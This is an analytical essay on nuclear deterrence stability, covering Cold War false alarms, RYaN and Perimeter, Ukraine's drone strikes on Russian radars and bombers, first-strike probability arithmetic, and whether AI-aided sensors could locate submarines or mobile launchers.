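In its report that April, the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, the same silos that had caused the alarm. It also proposed a small single-warhead missile, which the Air Force could make mobile, and arms control that would encourage both sides to move away from missiles with many warheads.

Its justification was that the silos were only one part of the deterrent, and that the Soviet Union would struggle to destroy both the silos and the bombers. Soviet submarine missiles could reach American bomber bases in perhaps 15 minutes, but only land-based missiles were accurate enough to attack silos, and those took about 30. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the president would have about 15 minutes after the bomber bases were hit to launch the silo missiles. If it timed the warheads to land together, the bombers would have about 15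 more minutes to escape. In either case, American submarines at sea would be unharmed.

This was a good answer to the claim that the United States faced disarmament, but a weaker argument for the MX. Putting ten warheads in each silo made the silos more tempting targets. The first half of the timing argument also works only if the president can decide, and the order can get through, while nuclear weapons are exploding on American soil. The commission also wanted the MX to show resolve and provide leverage in negotiations. Congress limited the MX force to 50 missiles, and the United States cancelled the small missile after the Cold War.

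A sense of vulnerability to a Soviet first strike was largely responsible for the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), but the vulnerability probably never existed. Podvig used Soviet archival documents to show that American analysts had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. He concluded that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and that Moscow had apparently relied on retaliation and never tried to build a force that could. Some American experts doubted the alarm at the time, partly because no planner could be sure how an untried attack on such a scale would go, as Arms Control Wonk's *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008) recalls.

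The commission had no access to those archives, but it still reached a reassuring conclusion because its reasoning held even if the silos were vulnerable.

American analysts sometimes underestimated Soviet forces. Around 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to need about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, and it built 709, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. They tended to overestimate the weapons that could reach America and underestimate those aimed at Europe. Soviet officers also misjudged American missile silos. They saw from satellite photographs that the silos were close together and poorly protected. This weakness frightened Americans, but the Soviet officers concluded that the missiles must be for striking first, since they looked unlikely to survive an attack. Former officials described this reasoning in interviews reported in the National Security Archive's *Previously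 Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

### Two false alarms at the warning centre

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which at the time controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. It looked realistic because data from an exercise used to test the warning software had got into the live system.

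Officers took about six minutes to establish that no attack was under way. They checked the satellites and radars directly, and none had detected a launch. In the meantime, missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked less convincing. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 220, but other command centres saw different numbers, which suggested a fault. Bomber crews started their engines anyway, and the airborne command post for the Pacific took off from Hawaii. The sensors again showed nothing, and officers called off the alert within minutes. Three days later, there was another false alarm while engineers were still looking for the cause of the first.

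They traced the fault to a computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other centres. To show that the lines were working, it continually sent test messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The system had no check that outgoing messages matched the incoming data.

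Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Armed Services Committee, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the computers. NORAD moved software testing to a separate site so that exercise data could not reach the operational system. It also changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack, and added checks to catch corrupted messages. The repairs were cheap, and each dealt with a known cause.

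The two senators also found that the false alarms were less unusual than they seemed. In the 18 months to June 1980, warning officers had held 147 conferences to evaluate signs of a possible attack, about eight a month. Almost all ended without anyone raising the alert. Checking one source against another worked each time, but the November alarm still led to aircraft movements that Soviet intelligence could observe. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter about the alarm within days.

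### Moscow's fear of a surprise attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and might strike without warning. He ordered a worldwide intelligence effort called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Soviet officers abroad were to watch for signs that a Western government was getting ready, such as lights on late in ministries, unusual movements by officials, or a blood drive. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, passed the instructions to them. He said that many of his colleagues did not believe in the threat but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

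According to the advisory board's later review, the KGB also had a computer model that combined some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political measures into one figure for Soviet strength, with American strength set at 100. Soviet officials regarded 60 as tolerably safe, but by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45. The figure measured relative power and was not evidence that anyone in Washington had decided to attack.

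Soviet leaders had grounds for worry. In November 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles could hit Soviet command posts within about ten minutes of launch, and Soviet officers believed the missiles could reach Moscow. The same month NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and some loaded nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Germany, noticed the activity and advised against raising the Western alert in response.

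The United States was not preparing an attack, but accounts differ on how close Soviet leaders came to believing that it was. American intelligence judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see war as imminent, and the historian Simon Miles has since argued that the scare is largely a myth. But a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the fear had been real and that American assessments had understated the danger, according to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*. The same board had complained in 1976 that the agencies took Soviet weapons too lightly. *Watching the Bear* supports a middle position. The limited evidence suggests that the Soviets considerably exaggerated Western hostility throughout the Cold War, and intelligence services on both sides assumed that the other would start the war.

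The Soviet Union had a second, more technical response. Since the 1970s it had been developing Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if a surprise attack killed the leadership, and it entered service in 1985. Soviet officers who worked on Perimeter say it relied on people to launch, although Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic. By the officers' account, leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shock waves and radiation, and check whether contact with the military command had been lost. If both conditions held, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the missile forces as they flew over the country. Designers considered a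 version without the officers, but the Soviet leadership did not adopt it.

Valery Yarynich, one of those officers, thought that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who trusts the system has less need to launch on warning, because they can switch it on and wait, and killing them would no longer prevent retaliation. The argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. The system has to interpret its sensors correctly during a possible nuclear attack, and the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could do little to deter American planners who had never heard of it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

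### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

The four earlier alarms were about attacks that never came, but in May 2024 Ukraine hit part of Russia's nuclear deterrent. A drone struck the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage to one of its two radar buildings. A few days later another drone flew well over 1,000 kilometres to a similar station near Orsk, where any damage was hard to see. Neither side published a reliable account of how long the Armavir radar was out of action.

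An American official told the *Washington Post* that the United States was concerned because the radars had not been supporting Russia's war and attacking them could make Russia think its deterrent was in danger. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia did use them to watch Ukrainian military activity. If that is true, the radars are another case of entanglement.

The attack of 1 June 2025, which Ukraine called Operation Spiderweb, was much larger. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries stopped near several air bases, the cabin roofs opened, and the drones flew out to attack bombers parked in the open.

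Estimates of the damage vary by a factor of four. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and a third of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Independent analysts who studied satellite images mostly counted around a dozen destroyed. The Russian government admitted that several aircraft had caught fire but said that it would repair them. Some of the difference arises because "hit" includes aircraft that can fly again. The totals also include Tu-22M3 bombers and other aircraft that arms-control treaties did not count as strategic. But Russia no longer builds the Tu-95, one of the types it lost, so it cannot replace the destroyed ones with new ones.

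AI had a supporting role. The SBU said that operators flew the drones by remote control over mobile-phone networks, and that if a drone lost its signal, software flew it along a planned route. According to Ukrainian accounts, engineers had used old Soviet aircraft in a museum to train the software to recognize vulnerable parts of the bombers. Nobody outside Ukraine has established how many drones relied on the software. It probably made jamming less effective, but it did not find the bombers, which commercial satellites could photograph, or get the drones across Russia, which was done by lorry. Resistance to jamming is useful against parked aircraft, but it is little indication of whether AI could find a submarine or a hidden mobile launcher.

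The White House said Ukraine had not told President Trump about the operation in advance. Keith Kellogg, his envoy for Ukraine, told Fox News that the risk was rising sharply, because an attack on part of an opponent's triad leaves the attacker unsure how the opponent will respond. He was less worried about the lost bombers than about their psychological effect on Russia and unconfirmed reports of a strike on a northern naval base. Trump spoke to Vladimir Putin on 4 June and said afterwards that Putin had told him, very strongly, that Russia would have to respond.

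Russia responded with conventional weapons. Within days it fired more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Ukraine in one night, which it described as retaliation. It also moved bombers to more distant bases. It did not use a nuclear weapon after either attack, most likely because neither came close to disrupting its ability to retaliate, which is the condition for nuclear use in its published policy. Russia still had other radars and its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and bombers are the part of its deterrent that matters least for a second strike. It also had much to lose, including Chinese support, and could hurt Ukraine badly without nuclear weapons.

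### Where the alarms led

The most useful inquiries were about things people could check. Navy scientists could test a sensor at sea, and engineers could find a bad chip. Team B, however, asked what Soviet leaders wanted, and its organizers had chosen members who already had an answer. RYaN had a similar flaw, because the officers sent to look for signs of an attack had little reason to report that they had found none.

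Alarms that built up over years led to new weapons. Fear for the silos helped produce the MX, and fear of a strike on the leadership produced Perimeter. These programmes outlasted the evidence for them, since the archives that undermined the "window of vulnerability" became available long after Congress had paid for the missiles.

None of the alarms is known to have made either side permanently adopt a policy of launching sooner. The false warnings and Able Archer led to temporary alerts, and the United States improved its checks after the false warnings. But the Scowcroft Commission relied partly on the president's ability to launch silo missiles during an attack, so an alarm can make a government more dependent on quick decisions even when its formal policy doesn't change.

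Governments found restraint easiest when enough of their deterrent was plainly safe. American officers in 1979 could wait for the radar readings partly because their submarines were at sea, and Russia in 2025 could absorb the loss of some bombers. No case shows how a government would behave if it believed all its weapons were about to become useless.

These five cases cannot establish how often such alarms lead to nuclear use. They were not chosen at random; they are famous and unusually well documented, and both governments survived them. Nobody knows how many similar alarms remain secret. Even in a random sample, five alarms without nuclear use would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate as high as 45 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing no nuclear use in five alarms would still be about 5 per cent (0.55^5).

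## How complete would a disarming first strike have to be?

None of those alarms involved a rival known to be able to destroy an entire nuclear force. Destroying all of a force is much harder than destroying most of it. Simple arithmetic shows how much harder, and sets the standard that any claim that AI has broken a deterrent must meet.

### Why 97 per cent is not enough

Suppose a state keeps N weapons in separate places, and an attack destroys each one with probability p, whatever happens to the others. Then

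expected survivors = N × (1 − p)

chance that none survives = p^N

If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each one, three launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.97^100, or about 4.8 per cent. The attacker would therefore fail to disarm the country completely about 19 times in 20. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, which allows one miss in roughly 2,000 attempts.

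A state has fewer submarines than launchers, but each submarine carries more warheads. If eight are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, it sinks all eight about 66 per cent of the time. Otherwise at least one escapes. An American boat carries 80 to 100 warheads, and Glaser and Fetter (2016), in a study of American nuclear strategy towards China, estimate that those warheads could kill more than 80 million people. The Chinese submarines they describe each carry 12 missiles with one warhead apiece. If a state had both the 100 launchers and the eight submarines, the attacker would have about a 3 per cent chance of destroying them all.

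The probability p covers both knowing where a launcher is and getting a working weapon there before the launcher moves or fires. Extra weapons can make up for unreliable ones. If each missile works 80 per cent of the time, five aimed at every launcher give a 99.97 per cent chance that at least one arrives. But extra missiles don't help if all five are aimed at the wrong place. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of having the right location for each launcher cannot raise p above 0.99, so its chance of destroying all 100 is at most 37 per cent.

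A nuclear weapon can miss a truck by some distance and still destroy it, so the attacker doesn't need its exact location. Glaser and Fetter estimate that destroying a launcher spotted driving down a highway might take between a few and a dozen warheads. At that rate, destroying 100 moving launchers would take 400 to 1,200 warheads, a large part of the 1,770 the United States has deployed.

The number of hidden targets also depends on when the attack comes. Chinese launchers have normally stayed in their garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker knows to look. The blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would therefore have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Glaser and Fetter set this case aside because they see no plausible reason for such an attack, and assume that an attack would come during a severe crisis or a conventional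 war. They cite estimates by RAND, an American research institute, that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would have survived an American strike in 2017 if China's forces were on low alert, and 41 to 72 if on high alert.

### When one system makes all the mistakes

The formula assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. That assumption fails if a single AI system locates them all, because a flaw in the system or a new kind of decoy can produce many wrong locations at once.

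Suppose the system works well nine days in ten, and on those days the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.999. On the other days something disrupts it and the probability falls to 0.709. The average probability is still 0.97, so an average of three launchers still survive. But the chance that none survives rises from 4.8 per cent to about 81 per cent. On a bad day about 29 launchers survive, which would practically never happen if the errors were independent.

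Shared errors thus make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely. This should worry a defender reassured by the first calculation, because having many launchers offers less protection if one system can find them all. It should also worry an attacker, who needs to know how a strike would turn out on a particular day and can't learn that from an average of three survivors.

Testing would be of limited help. Even if errors were independent, an attacker would need about 6,000 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that p was at least 0.9995. If errors were shared, locating 6,000 targets correctly in one afternoon, against the same decoys and in the same weather, would be closer to passing a single test.

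An attacker also cannot rehearse the strike against the enemy's real forces. It can fire its missiles on a test range and practise tracking the enemy's launchers in peacetime, but in a crisis the enemy would disperse the launchers, jam sensors and perhaps use decoys it had never shown before. A system trained on peacetime behaviour would be least tested in a crisis, when the attacker would most need it to work. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asked whether a president would accept a claim that an AI knew "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Given the calculation, the president would have good reason to ask how the system had performed against forces that were trying to hide.

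The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991 is a rare wartime test of how well an attacker can destroy mobile launchers. According to Glaser and Fetter, American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties over six weeks without a confirmed kill of any of the approximately 30 launchers, while Iraq fired 88 missiles. They caution against reading too much into this, because American forces often found launchers but could not locate them precisely enough for conventional bombs, and because Chinese launchers are much larger than Iraqi ones. Still, the attackers controlled the air and had six weeks, whereas a disarming strike would have to succeed within minutes.

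### Do a few surviving weapons deter as well as many?

So far "success" has meant that nothing survives. Whether an attacker needs that much depends on how it would regard a small retaliation.

One view is that a handful of surviving weapons is enough to deter a first strike. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as the result of a catastrophic blunder. "Ten bombs on ten cities", he added, "would be a disaster beyond history". Glaser and Fetter largely agree, and calculate that ten medium-sized warheads on the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

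Glaser and Fetter's best example is a Pentagon memorandum from the late 1960s. In it, Clark Clifford, then secretary of defence, told President Johnson that if a first strike and missile defences could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviets would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million American lives but not at the risk of 120 million, and it is hard to think of anything.

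On this view, even doubtful retaliation can deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* places it at the optimistic end of the debate, where a vulnerable arsenal still has a large deterrent effect. China has come closest to relying on this view. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020) built a simplified nuclear exchange model to estimate what China could still have fired back after a hypothetical Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in all three cases, and concluded that China's own standard for effective deterrence was very low.

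In an earlier talk on the model, Wu (2019) explained why China accepted this. Its leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of making them hard to destroy and placed great weight on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level.

The model is evidence of what China could have done, not evidence that fear of Chinese retaliation prevented an attack, since Washington and Moscow may not have wanted to attack in those years. An older case suggests that a token force can be too weak to deter. Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* notes that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons. Wu infers that an attacker's doubts deter only if they are large enough. By his account, the two superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate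 only after it deployed the DF-3, a new intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s, and Chinese leaders were not confident of that ability until the mid-1980s.

### The case for damage limitation

Supporters of damage limitation have a different situation in mind. A war or crisis is going badly, and a leader fears that the enemy is about to launch everything. Glaser and Fetter oppose the policy but explain its logic fairly. At that point the leader is choosing between possibly suffering a full attack and certainly suffering a weaker one. Counting only the country's own dead, striking first saves lives on average if

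chance that the enemy will attack anyway > deaths from the surviving weapons ÷ deaths from a full attack

With Clifford's figures, the right-hand side is between 8 per cent (10 million ÷ 120 million) and 33 per cent (40 million ÷ 120 million). A leader who thought war more likely than that would have a reason to strike, even while expecting to lose millions of people.

The more enemy launchers a state expects to destroy by striking first, the less evidence it needs of a coming attack to justify the strike. If AI raised its chance of destroying each of 100 launchers from 70 to 97 per cent, the enemy would be left with an average of three launchers instead of 30. Three might deter about as well as 30 in calm times, but in a crisis the state might strike first on much weaker evidence, and both sides would know this. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if the chance of destroying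 each launcher stayed well below the 99.95 per cent needed to disarm an enemy reliably.

Damage limitation might also help before a war starts, because an American threat to defend an ally such as Japan would be easier to believe if the president could expect to lose fewer cities. Talmadge (2019), in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship*, notes that Washington has long resisted acknowledging that it and China are mutually vulnerable.

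Missile defence can make an incomplete first strike more attractive. Suppose that each of the 100 launchers carries one warhead, that missiles work 80 per cent of the time and that two interceptors, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, meet every warhead. These are Glaser and Fetter's assumptions for a Chinese attack without countermeasures. If the first strike has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the defence raises the chance that no warhead lands from about 9 per cent to about 31 per cent. Glaser and Fetter expect China to use decoys and attack the tracking radars, which would let most of its warheads through.

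Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, make the strongest technical case that disarming first strikes are becoming practical. They argue that better accuracy has weakened the protection silos once offered, and that better sensors are making concealment less effective. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of the article, they estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent today.

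They write that a plausible strike could now eliminate an arsenal of 200 silos. If misses are independent, two warheads per silo leave two survivors on average and a 13 per cent chance that none survive. Three per silo raise that chance to 82 per cent, and four per silo, or 800 warheads in total, raise it to 98 per cent. Leitenberg (2026) stresses in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that counterforce capability depends on the number of hardened targets and whether the victim launches on warning, as well as on the attacker's weapons.

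Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They argue that if arms control reduces only nuclear weapons, non-nuclear forces will have fewer targets to destroy while they keep improving. They accept that counterforce may provoke arms races and more dangerous ways of deploying weapons. But they doubt that restraint would prevent this, since the sensors and precise weapons the United States will build for conventional war can also threaten nuclear forces.

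Glaser and Fetter judged in 2016 that the United States could only modestly limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. China then had about 20 missiles in silos and 25 on mobile launchers that could reach American cities. If American intelligence had found every operational silo, an American first strike would have a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying all the silo missiles. The mobile missiles would probably survive if China dispersed them early and operated them well. Allowing for launch failures, about 20 would launch successfully, and at least ten warheads would probably reach the United States.

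They thought this small advantage was not worth defending. American and Japanese conventional forces could deter a large Chinese attack without it, and trying to keep it would push both sides towards acting early in a crisis. China could also restore its deterrent by adding launchers and decoys, provided it ran its forces competently. They conceded that the Soviet Union had the same incentive to run its forces competently and did not always manage it. Their confidence about Japan rests on a conventional balance that they said was already moving in China's favour.

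China has since made the attacker's task harder by building many more launchers. It now has about 475 with intercontinental range, including those in the new silo fields that Wieninger (2025) describes in *China's Nuclear Rise*. For an attacker to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them, each launcher's chance of surviving could be no more than about one in 9,000. Some of the silos may be empty, but an attacker who cannot tell which would have to hit them all. Matching that growth would also be expensive for the United States. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press themselves warned that planning to strike only military targets would lead to large arsenals and probably a three-sided arms race.

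## Could AI find hidden missiles or stop those that survive?

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find its submarines at sea and, in Russia and China, its mobile launchers, then shoot down any missiles it had missed. AI helps most when sensors already collect more data than people can examine. It is therefore fairly well suited to finding mobile launchers, because satellites photograph the roads they drive on, but poorly suited to finding submarines, because usually no sensor is close enough to record anything useful.

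### Listening for submarines

Passive sonar, the main way to find a submerged submarine, uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of the boat's machinery and propeller without emitting any sound. The microphones also pick up waves, animals and merchant ships, so a computer has to decide whether each stretch of sound includes noise from a submarine. Over a large area, it makes thousands or millions of these decisions every hour.

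A computer used to detect submarines by sound can miss a real one or report one that isn't there. Stefanick explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that reducing one error increases the other. A system sensitive enough to react to faint sounds produces more false alarms than operators can check, while a less sensitive one misses quiet submarines.

AI can ease this trade-off. A neural network trained on recordings may recognize a pattern that older software treats as noise, and software can also combine faint readings from several sensors when none would justify an alarm alone. A little physics helps to show how much this is worth. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so

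detection range ∝ √(submarine's noise ÷ faintest noise the system can pick out)

If AI lets a sonar system detect a sound half as strong, its range grows about 1.4 times and the area it covers doubles. But if the enemy's next submarine is ten times quieter, the range falls to about a third and the area to a tenth. These figures are only a guide, because the ocean bends and scatters sound, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming water will alter how well submarines can hide.

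Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026). He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and called the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Software cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor, and it cannot always interpret the signals that did. To follow a submarine, a computer has to link one detection to the next, and Stefanick notes that this can fail even with unlimited computing power if there are too many false alarms. One remedy is to combine the raw recordings from all the sensors before deciding whether anything is there. This finds fainter targets, but the sensors must send far more data over links that an enemy can jam or cut.

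The alternative is active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It works against a boat that makes no noise, and navies rely on it more as submarines get quieter. But the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar operator can hear the echo, so they have time to leave. Builders also cover hulls with coatings that absorb sound.

### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

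A missile submarine's steel hull, about 170 metres long, slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector ten times as far away would have to be about a thousand times as sensitive, and it would then also pick up more of the field's natural variation. Aircraft carry magnetic detectors, but crews use them to confirm a submarine's position from about a kilometre or less, after another sensor has detected it nearby.

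Submarines also stir the water behind them, and under some conditions this disturbs the surface enough for radar on an aircraft or satellite to detect. The effect is weaker when the submarine is deep and slow, which is how missile submarines patrol. Stefanick found no evidence that radar could reliably search the open ocean for them.

Lasers are limited because water absorbs and scatters their light. If clear water removes 3 per cent of the light in every metre, only about 0.2 per cent of a beam survives the trip to a submarine 100 metres down and back, and about five parts in a million survive if the submarine is at 200 metres. A laser can therefore inspect only a small patch of fairly shallow water, from almost directly overhead.

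The *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* is more pessimistic, warning that magnetic and light-based instruments are gaining range and precision and that missile submarines could become exposed. It adds that new detectors are unlikely to upset strategic stability unless the other side finds out about them. This is true up to a point, since a government that does not know its submarines are exposed will not panic. But it will not fix the problem either, and its rival could keep the advantage until a crisis.

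Supporters of AI often suggest combining all these sensors, which can reduce false alarms where the sensors cover the same water. If two sensors independently raise false alarms one time in a hundred, both will raise one together only one time in 10,000. But a magnetic detector with a range of one kilometre can't help confirm a possible submarine that a sonar array picks up 30 kilometres away, unless an aircraft flies out to look.

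### How many drones would it take?

One way to compensate for sensors' short range is to use many of them. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes how AI could coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to locate and stalk missile submarines. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, in September 2025, argued that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are eroding the submarine's old advantage. Drones are also getting cheap by naval standards. According to The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, one type of American drone ship would cost about $20 million, compared with $1 billion for a new frigate.

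American submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. A drone that could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres would cover about 314 square kilometres, so covering 20 million square kilometres would take about 64,000 drones. At $20 million each, they would cost about $1.3 trillion. If the range were 30 kilometres, about 7,000 drones would be enough, and they would cost about $140 billion, which a superpower could afford.

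The case for drones depends heavily on detection range, and nobody publishes those figures for the newest submarines. Stefanick thinks passive sonar ranges are shrinking for all submarines despite better processing. If he is right, the number of drones needed is growing.

Following a submarine is a separate problem from finding it. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. A single drone can work out the distance only by manoeuvring much more nimbly than its target, and it would also need greater speed and endurance to follow the submarine over a long patrol. Several drones could work out the distance by comparing directions, but their messages might reveal their presence. Underwater drones usually lack the endurance for a long pursuit, and Stefanick thinks they are unlikely to reliably trail missile submarines in the next decade or two. Surface drone ships can carry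 more fuel, but an enemy can see and sink them.

China is trying to build a network on this scale. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a plan for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised part of this near Vladivostok, linking their communications and sharing tracks in real time, but an exercise in home waters does not show that they could cover the Pacific. The Hoover Institution's *Submarines* judges that China is getting better at searching for submarines but that American boats are still quite good at evading detection.

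### When the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines on a large scale in the late 1960s and 1970s.

The Navy had laid a chain of seabed microphones, called SOSUS, that made use of a layer of water where sound can travel hundreds of miles without fading much. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slower water in between, so they stay in that layer.

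Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to enter the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. When SOSUS detected a boat there, it gave a rough position, and an American attack submarine went to meet the boat and followed it, sometimes for the whole patrol. If the American submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times in 1970.

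Spying also helped. The United States reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed and learned how the submarines patrolled and when they needed repairs. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that his staff could count the Soviet boats "and know exactly where they were".

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines with longer-range missiles that could hit the United States from Soviet home waters. Ships and aircraft protected the submarines there, and the sea was too shallow for sound to carry as far. The Americans responded with ships that towed long microphone arrays, and with small arrays they could lay quickly. They also tried to detect submarines leaving port.

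Long and Green tell this history to show that outside experts can be too confident. The physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long, yet the US Navy was already trailing many Soviet submarines. Unclassified reassurances, including Sanchez's and Stefanick's, therefore call for some caution. But much of the evidence for American success comes from former naval officers, and many of the records are still secret.

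The conditions were also unusually good for the Americans. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through the Greenland gap, and American attack submarines were quiet enough to follow them. Cote (2019) warns against generalizing about missile submarines, because their safety depends on whose boats they are, who is looking for them and what technology each side has. American boats today are very quiet and sail straight into open ocean, so even a much better listening system would lack the advantage that the gap gave SOSUS.

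### Protected waters and a 20-year forecast

Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly in waters near their own coasts, which naval writers call bastions. A smaller area should be easier to search, but aircraft, warships, mines and seabed sensors guard it, and Stefanick argues that the defender gains more than the searcher.

He begins with the search itself. Imagine an American attack submarine that could sweep the whole bastion once in a time T. If its target stayed still, it would certainly find it by then. But a moving submarine may wander into water that the searcher has just left. If both move at random, the usual formula is

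chance of finding it by time t = 1 − e^(−t ÷ T)

The searcher needs about three times T to reach a 95 per cent chance and 4.6 times T to reach 99 per cent, and it never reaches certainty. If T, the time one sweep takes, is ten days, the search takes about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance and 46 days for 99 per cent, or longer if decoys or active sonar distract the searcher.

Meanwhile the defender's sensors are searching for the attack submarine. If two such searches run at steady rates, the chance that the defender succeeds first is

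defender's rate ÷ (defender's rate + attacker's rate)

Suppose an attack submarine would take 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors would take 20 days on average to find the attack submarine. The defender would then detect the attack submarine first three times in four. It can improve those odds by laying more sensors on its own seabed, which is far easier than laying them off an enemy's coast. A missile submarine can also sail past friendly sensors so that they detect anyone following it.

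Stefanick therefore concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. New sensors and drones will do more to protect them than to threaten them.

This is a careful argument, but it assumes that China and Russia improve their technology at roughly the same pace as the United States and its allies. It is also more convincing for a long crisis than for a short one, in which a searcher might find a submarine by luck before the defender's sensors detected the searcher. A well-guarded bastion also does little to protect a fleet that keeps most of its submarines in port.

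China is the hardest case to judge. It has only six missile submarines. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated China's current class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, but some Chinese sources have claimed that the boats are about as quiet as older American ones. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired Navy intelligence captain, told Congress that the boats were not so loud that the United States could find them "with high certainty" once a crisis began. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and these would have many other tasks in a war with China.

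### Finding launchers from space

A mobile launcher is much more exposed than a submarine. It can weigh 100 tonnes or more, needs strong roads, and travels with other vehicles. Satellites can photograph it, and their number has grown quickly.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe how commercial satellites have improved. In the late 1980s, two French satellites could photograph a given place once a day, with each pixel covering 10 metres. The American company Planet now has 21 SkySat satellites that average six visits a day with half-metre pixels, and it plans to reach 30 visits. It also has more than 150 small satellites that photograph the whole Earth daily with 4-metre pixels. A launcher 20 metres long is only about five pixels long in the 4-metre images, which makes it hard to tell from an ordinary lorry, but it is 40 pixels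 long in the half-metre images, which gives software more detail to analyse.

The time between satellite visits matters as much as the detail in the images. Six visits a day leave an average gap of four hours, in which a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel 120 kilometres. With 30 visits, the gap falls to 48 minutes and the distance to 24 kilometres. These averages assume a clear view, but ordinary cameras need daylight and cannot photograph through cloud.

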